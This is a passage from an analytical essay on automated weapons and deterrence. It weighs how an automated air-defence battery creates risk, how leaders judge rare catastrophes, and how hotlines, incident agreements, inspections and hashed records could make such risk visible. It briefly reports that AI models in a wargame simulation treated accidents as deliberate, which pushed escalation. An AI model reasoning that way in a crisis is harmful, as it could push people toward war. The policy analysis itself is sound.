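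The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has also argued that rivals couldn't observe enough for the proposal to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but these are poor measures of progress, and a breakthrough might happen too quickly for them to report it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, focus on AGI, which they define as AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. If states believe that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to start a war to stop a rival from getting it, especially if the rival can't credibly promise not to use it that way. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AGI would give its owner complete dominance, so states could go to war over an advantage that nobody would have gained. They don't reject deterrence entirely, and suggest that carefully designed deterrence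 measures could be one alternative to an AI race.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states make clear in advance how they would respond at each stage, to reduce the danger of mistakes. That would help prevent misunderstandings about the threatened responses, but a state would still have to judge whether a project was dangerous enough to act on.

### Why many incidents end in restraint

AI may also have no large or consistent effect on deterrence. Lonergan thinks military AI is heavily hyped, and argues that its effect will depend on what the AI does and what a state is trying to deter. She cites Edward Geist, who argues that AI may help militaries deceive each other more than it helps them see. If so, a disarming strike would become harder, and the fear of one that drives many pre-emption scenarios would be misplaced.

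AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is even more dismissive of the idea that AI will start a nuclear war any time soon. One reason for such confidence, according to Horowitz, is that leaders usually want to keep control of nuclear weapons and avoid limiting their own options. That makes them less likely to automate a launch deliberately, but it gives little protection against a mistake like the one about the Chinese ship.

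Evidence about lost drones is more direct. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which national security professionals responded to the loss of either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Players showed more restraint when they lost a drone. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make states more willing to start risky missions but less likely to escalate if an enemy shoots one down. The total risk could still rise. If drones tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each one escalated, the expected number of escalations would be 50 per cent higher.

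A real case followed this pattern in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved air strikes on Iran, then called them off. He said he had learned that about 150 people would probably die, which he thought was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces could also have shot down a crewed American aircraft nearby but had chosen not to.

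Trump also suggested that someone in Iran had fired by mistake, although Iran said it had acted on purpose. His guess may have been wrong, but it gave him another reason not to retaliate. By contrast, the AI models in Payne's simulation treated accidents as deliberate.

The loss of a drone still brought the United States close to bombing Iran, and Trump may have held back partly because he wanted to avoid a war in the Middle East. Six months later, he responded much more forcefully to a rocket attack that killed an American contractor in Iraq, and the crisis that followed led to Iran's mistaken attack on the Ukrainian airliner. A battery that shoots down a drone is therefore less likely to start a war than one that kills a pilot, even if the same software error causes both shots.

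### How people judge rare and enormous losses

Leaders can judge the probability of disaster correctly and still run too much risk if they don't fully grasp how bad the disaster would be. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could help start a nuclear war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. One such blind spot is psychic numbing, which Slovic has studied for decades. In a 1997 experiment, he and his colleagues asked people to compare aid programmes that would each save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People valued the programme more when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

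Suppose the leader in the running example reacts to the disaster as if it meant a loss of 99 instead of 990. The greatest risk the leader will accept rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, so the leader would send the patrol at a risk of 3 per cent, even with a perfect estimate of that risk. Better information about the battery wouldn't correct this mistake. The refugee experiment shows that people can undervalue large numbers of lives, but it doesn't show that a head of government would discount a nuclear war by a factor of even close to ten.

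People also respond differently to a rare danger depending on how they learn about it. In a 2004 experiment, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3 and a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Among those who read the odds, 64 per cent chose the certain loss, compared with only 28 per cent of those who had to learn the odds by trying out the options. Many in the second group tried the risky option so few times that they rarely or never saw the large loss.

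This may help explain why the same system could frighten survey participants but not a government that had observed it for years. The British participants read an explicit description of an automated threat, while a rival that has watched the battery for months is more like someone who has tried the risky option a few times without a loss. A leak or intelligence warning could alarm that rival by giving it a frightening description.

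| Outcome | Conditions that make it more likely | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing on | The danger is hidden, or long experience has been uneventful | Moderate: B-59 and laboratory experiments, but not with military AI |
| Conceding | The threat is explicit and complying looks much safer | Limited: British MPs were more willing to back down, but saw little change in risk |
| Restraint | Nobody has died and leaders have time to check what happened | Moderate for drones, weaker for nuclear crises |
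| Pre-emption | Complying brings no safety, weapons look vulnerable and time is short | Weak: mostly theory, and historians dispute Able Archer |

The lack of a nuclear war since 1945 is only weak evidence against panic. If five crises had each carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding it in all five would still have been 59 per cent.

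## Can the risk be made visible without being removed?

An operator can show a rival that an automated system exists, when it is on and roughly what sets it off, while leaving much of the danger in place. Showing how often the system errs is harder. Hotlines and some other popular measures make a crisis safer more than they help rivals judge the risk, so a state that wants to use the risk as a threat has less reason to favor them.

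### Deterring and reassuring at once

To deter through risk, a state has to show that it has given up some control. The operator of the air-defence battery wants to deter in this way but also to reassure its rival, which requires showing that it has kept that control.

These aims conflict less if the rival believes that the danger arises only when it crosses the line. In the running example, the prize is 10 and the loss is 990. Suppose the rival thinks the battery carries a 2 per cent risk of disaster whether or not the patrol flies. Defying then leaves the rival about 10 better off than complying, so it flies the patrol. If the operator convinces the rival that complying carries a risk of only 0.2 per cent, defying leaves it about 8 worse off, and it keeps the patrol at home. The reassurance makes the threat work without making the patrol any more dangerous.

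One way to make the risk visible is to limit the learned system with a written rule. Engineers could program the battery to fire without approval only at aircraft within 20 kilometres of the coast, regardless of its classifier's output. Nobody could predict exactly which aircraft inside the zone it would fire at, but aircraft outside would be safe from unapproved fire as long as the rule worked. An airliner that strayed into the zone would still be in danger, and the rival would still need some reason to trust the rule.

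### Signals that cost something

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines what would make a signal about AI costly enough to believe. It starts with Fearon's tied hands and sunk costs. A government ties its hands by publicly committing to test its models, and sinks costs by building expensive test facilities. The report adds two more types. A state incurs instalment costs over time, for example by submitting to continuing verification. It incurs reducible costs at the start but can partly recover them later through its own behaviour. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is one example.

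Instalment costs suit software particularly well because a promise about today's version of the battery is weak evidence about next month's update. If the operator has agreed to readmit inspectors after every update, the rival gets new evidence each time, and a refusal would be a warning. Better displays and controls for the crew might be a reducible cost. An operator that relies on its crew would recover some of the money through fewer accidents, but one that planned to leave the battery on automatic would recover much less.

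The CSET report also discusses restraint by companies, including Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until competitors had released similar products, which lost it an early lead. Sacrifices like this can signal restraint more easily than loss of control. A state can accept inspections to show that it has a working stop button, but it is very unlikely to let inspectors confirm that its crews are exhausted.

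Even a costly signal can confuse its intended audience. The CSET report recommends including such signals in tabletop exercises with allies and competitors, which would show whether the other side understands them. RAND's wargame did not settle whether the other side understands autonomy settings.

### What each measure would tell a rival

Most proposals for making the risk easier to judge are confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps that lower the chance of a misunderstanding leading to conflict. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* takes four common types from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, setting rules of the road for military operations, and limiting military readiness. The table compares seven measures by what a rival facing the battery could learn from them.

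| Measure | Is it switched on? | What triggers it? | How often does it err? | Mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public doctrine | No | In outline | No | Either aim |
| Demonstration | Only on that day | Only the cases shown | Very little, unless observers choose the cases | Deterrence |
| Marking or notice | Yes, if honest | Where and when, but not which aircraft | No, but it shows which days count as evidence | Both aims |
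| Shared test results | No | Partly | Yes, for the tested conditions | Reassurance |
| Outside evaluator | Only during a visit | Partly, without the details | Yes, for the tested conditions | Reassurance |
| Incidents agreement | If it requires notice | Through rules of conduct | Partly, from reported incidents | Reassurance |
| Hotline | If the operator says so | Rarely | One incident at a time | Reassurance |

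All seven would also confirm that the system exists, although a hotline might do so only after something had gone wrong.

**Public doctrine.** Two states can publish the same words and mean different things by them. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals from September 2026 by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution. Jiang wants the United States and China to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that neither can use the phrase to justify more autonomy than the other expects. For the battery, a useful definition would make clear whether a ten-second chance to press a stop button counts.

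In a demonstration, an operator that chooses the target, the weather and the day can show its system at its best. Observers would learn far more if they could bring their own drones and decide how to fly them. By the 3/n rule, 300 varied flights without a wrongful shot would put the error rate below about 1 per cent in those conditions. Such a result would reassure airlines, but an operator hoping to frighten its rival might not want to hold the test.

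**Markings and notices.** In 2023, California and Nevada allowed Mercedes-Benz to use turquoise lights that show when a car is driving itself. An air-defense battery could broadcast a similar signal by radio, or its operator could warn pilots in advance when automatic mode would be on. The operator could also fake the signal to look more dangerous, or leave it off to look safer.

An honest signal would also stop a rival from overestimating the battery's safety after days without incident. Suppose 10,000 harmless aircraft pass the battery safely over 50 days. If the battery was on automatic throughout, its error rate is probably below 0.03 per cent. If it was on automatic for only five of those days, only 1,000 of the flights count, and the error rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. Without the signal, the rival cannot tell which figure to use.

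States may prefer to share their testing methods rather than their test results. A rival would then learn how carefully the operator looks for errors, but not how many it finds. Horowitz worries that disclosure could help an opponent make its own AI more reliable and therefore more effective. He suggests looking for a modern equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because sharing these locks improves safety without improving capability. He admits it is unclear how this would work for AI.

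An evaluator that both sides trust could test the system privately and publish only whether it met an agreed standard. To solve a similar problem in nuclear inspections, American, Russian and International Atomic Energy Agency experts worked between 1996 and 2002 to develop equipment that could measure secret nuclear material but show inspectors only whether the material met agreed criteria.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* says that AI developers must provide transparency and access for testing, but assigns states the main responsibility for nuclear operations because they control the arsenals. An evaluator could therefore examine a company's model thoroughly and still know little about the weapon that uses it, the instructions it receives or the crew that supervises it.

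### Lessons from incidents at sea

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. In May 1967, the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later, a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In May 1972, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required ships to keep clear of each other and required advance warning of dangerous activities. It also banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns at a passing ship. The two navies agreed to meet every year to review how it was working.

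Horowitz proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, which would encourage states to share information about the ones they deploy and to notify each other in ways that keep an accident from escalating. He expects it to work best in peacetime and accepts that some uncertainty would remain, because nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is. He thinks the original 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly.

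Two features of the 1972 agreement might help with hidden autonomy. First, most of its rules concern visible behaviour. A captain could see that another ship had come too close without knowing who gave the order, and the same rule could apply to a drone whether a pilot or a program was steering it. Second, the agreement required ships exercising with submerged submarines to signal that the submarines were there, since other ships could not see them. A crew might similarly signal that its battery was on automatic.

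Such rules make accidents less likely, but they do little to stop a state that intends to cause an incident. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, although the agreement was in force.

### What a hotline can and cannot explain

A hotline mainly changes what happens after an error. A convincing call could make a wrongful shot much less likely to end in disaster without changing the battery. That also makes the patrol safer, so a state relying on the threat might not want to answer the call.

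Leaders have used hotlines to prevent this kind of misunderstanding. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the area to investigate an Israeli attack on the *Liberty*, an American ship. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary.

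How convincing a call is depends on how often states lie about accidents. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that a shot was accidental. If operators report every real accident but also describe one in five deliberate shots as accidents, a call raises the rival's estimate to 47 per cent. If a yearly review of incidents made lying riskier and cut false claims to one in 20, the same call would raise it to 78 per cent. A hotline would therefore be more useful alongside an incidents agreement.

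Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents, but according to The Straits Times he also warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak could give people time to use the hotline, much as the five-second pause in the flash crash gave traders time to react. But it would also remove some of the risk that a coercing state was trying to create.

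### What exists in late 2026

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp called China's agreement a valuable first step that left much work to do. The Arms Control Association writes that the principle still has no agreed definitions or means of holding states to account. According to The Straits Times, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the statement an important point of agreement but sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

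Both governments have kept using similar language since Biden left office. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 Xi called for AI always to remain under human control. The statement covers only nuclear weapons, so a rival cannot use it to judge the risk from a conventional air-defence battery whose mistake might start a war.

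In February 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under its voluntary principles, states should test military AI, train its users and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. According to Horowitz, sixty countries have endorsed it. Neither China nor Russia was among the first to do so, which limits the declaration's value in the crises that matter most here. The original principles also included human control over nuclear decisions, but the revised version of November 2023, which states went on to endorse, left that out. A rival can learn from the declaration what an endorsing state says it will do, but not whether a particular weapon passed its tests.

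**The US–China incident channel.** In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

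The US and China were still building the channel in mid-November. In a speech that month, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it was meant to let each country quickly warn the other of serious incidents. According to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Russian-language account of the speech, he meant incidents involving a country's own models. The operator would therefore have to discover the incident first, which took OpenAI up to 54 days in the Medicare case. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) adds that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would not necessarily include sharing test results.

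The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer the hotline on each side. Different people would need to answer for a stolen model than for a mistaken missile launch. The same article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline could help if AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, because it is unclear how either government would otherwise show that it had not ordered an attack.

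Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. On the same day, they and President Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration promising talks on reducing nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the declaration set no deadline or format. The talks could still be useful, because Russia has made no public commitment to human control comparable to those of the other four powers.

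Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, has launched a project to find cooperative measures on AI and nuclear weapons, including ones that Beijing might accept. The centre thinks such measures may have better prospects than traditional arms control, since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It writes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it.

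Perry World House disputes the common view that AI changes too fast for agreements to keep up. It argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would cover capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months. It also expects AI's commercial origins to help, because standards and testing practices are already partly public and governments can refer to them without revealing secret programmes. Horowitz directs the centre, so its optimism is not independent support for his proposals. Its point about slow adoption also fits whole weapons programmes better than software updates, which can change a fielded system overnight.

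### Objections to making the risk visible

Critics can fairly say that nobody can verify a pledge of human control. A rival cannot see a software setting. The states that most want automatic weapons also have the least reason to give them up, and Horowitz expects countries that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack to be less willing to sign such a pledge. A country's own law can make a pledge somewhat more believable, because officials would then have to ignore the law to break it. AI Frontiers points to Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, which calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, although it accepts that laws can change or be ignored.

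Partial verification may also be possible after the fact. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a record of each attack, including the human decision to fire. The state would give an outside body a hash of each record, a short code that does not reveal the record's contents but no longer matches if anyone alters them. That body could later ask for some of the records and check them against their hashes.

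In the earlier example, the operator kept its promise only if the chance of exposure was above 25 per cent. If the outside body checks one record in 20, it has about a 26 per cent chance of catching an operator that breaks its promise six times, but only a 5 per cent chance of catching one that breaks it once, on the most dangerous night of a crisis. Records can therefore discourage a habit of cheating much better than they can reassure a rival in the middle of a crisis.

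Disclosing the triggers could also help a rival avoid them or disguise its aircraft. In September 2018, a Syrian air-defence missile shot down a Russian Il-20 surveillance aircraft, killing 15 people. Russia accused Israeli pilots of using the aircraft as cover, which Israel denied. If the battery's operator announced that it never fires at aircraft broadcasting an airliner's identification code, a rival might copy the code and endanger real airliners.

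The operator can reduce this danger by publishing the boundary of the zone and keeping the classifier secret. A rival that avoids the zone does what the operator wants. Avoiding the zone weakens the threat only if the rival can still cross the line without setting off the battery, so the published zone needs to match the line closely. Airlines need to know where the zone is, but not how the software distinguishes a bomber from an airliner.

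A rival that knows the risk precisely can also take nearly as much risk as it will accept. If it accepts a risk of up to 1 per cent, it will fly a patrol that it knows carries a 0.8 per cent risk. If the operator then raises the risk to 1.2 per cent, the rival can cut its time in the zone by a third and bring the risk back to 0.8 per cent. Uncertainty about the risk might have deterred a cautious rival, though it might also have encouraged a hopeful one.

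In practice, no disclosure would be that precise. The operator can publish an error rate for the battery, with wide bounds, but neither side can publish the chance that a wrongful shot leads to war. Measures that reveal the machine's share of the risk therefore leave much of the total risk uncertain, because the rest depends on how frightened governments respond.

Making automation visible may also lead rivals to copy it. If one state seems to gain leverage from an automatic battery, its rival may build one too, and the two systems could then trigger each other. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns of a "race to the bottom" in which countries field poorly tested AI because they fear that others will do so first. It suggests that competitive pressure may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First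 World War.

Secrecy would not necessarily prevent such a race, since a state that cannot see what its rival is doing may assume the worst. The effect of openness depends on which facts the rival sees. If it sees a state win a dispute with an automatic battery, it has a reason to copy the system. It has less reason to rush if it sees crews approving every shot and engineers delaying a system that failed its tests, so an operator that fears a race has a reason to publicise such restraint, even though doing so makes its battery less frightening.
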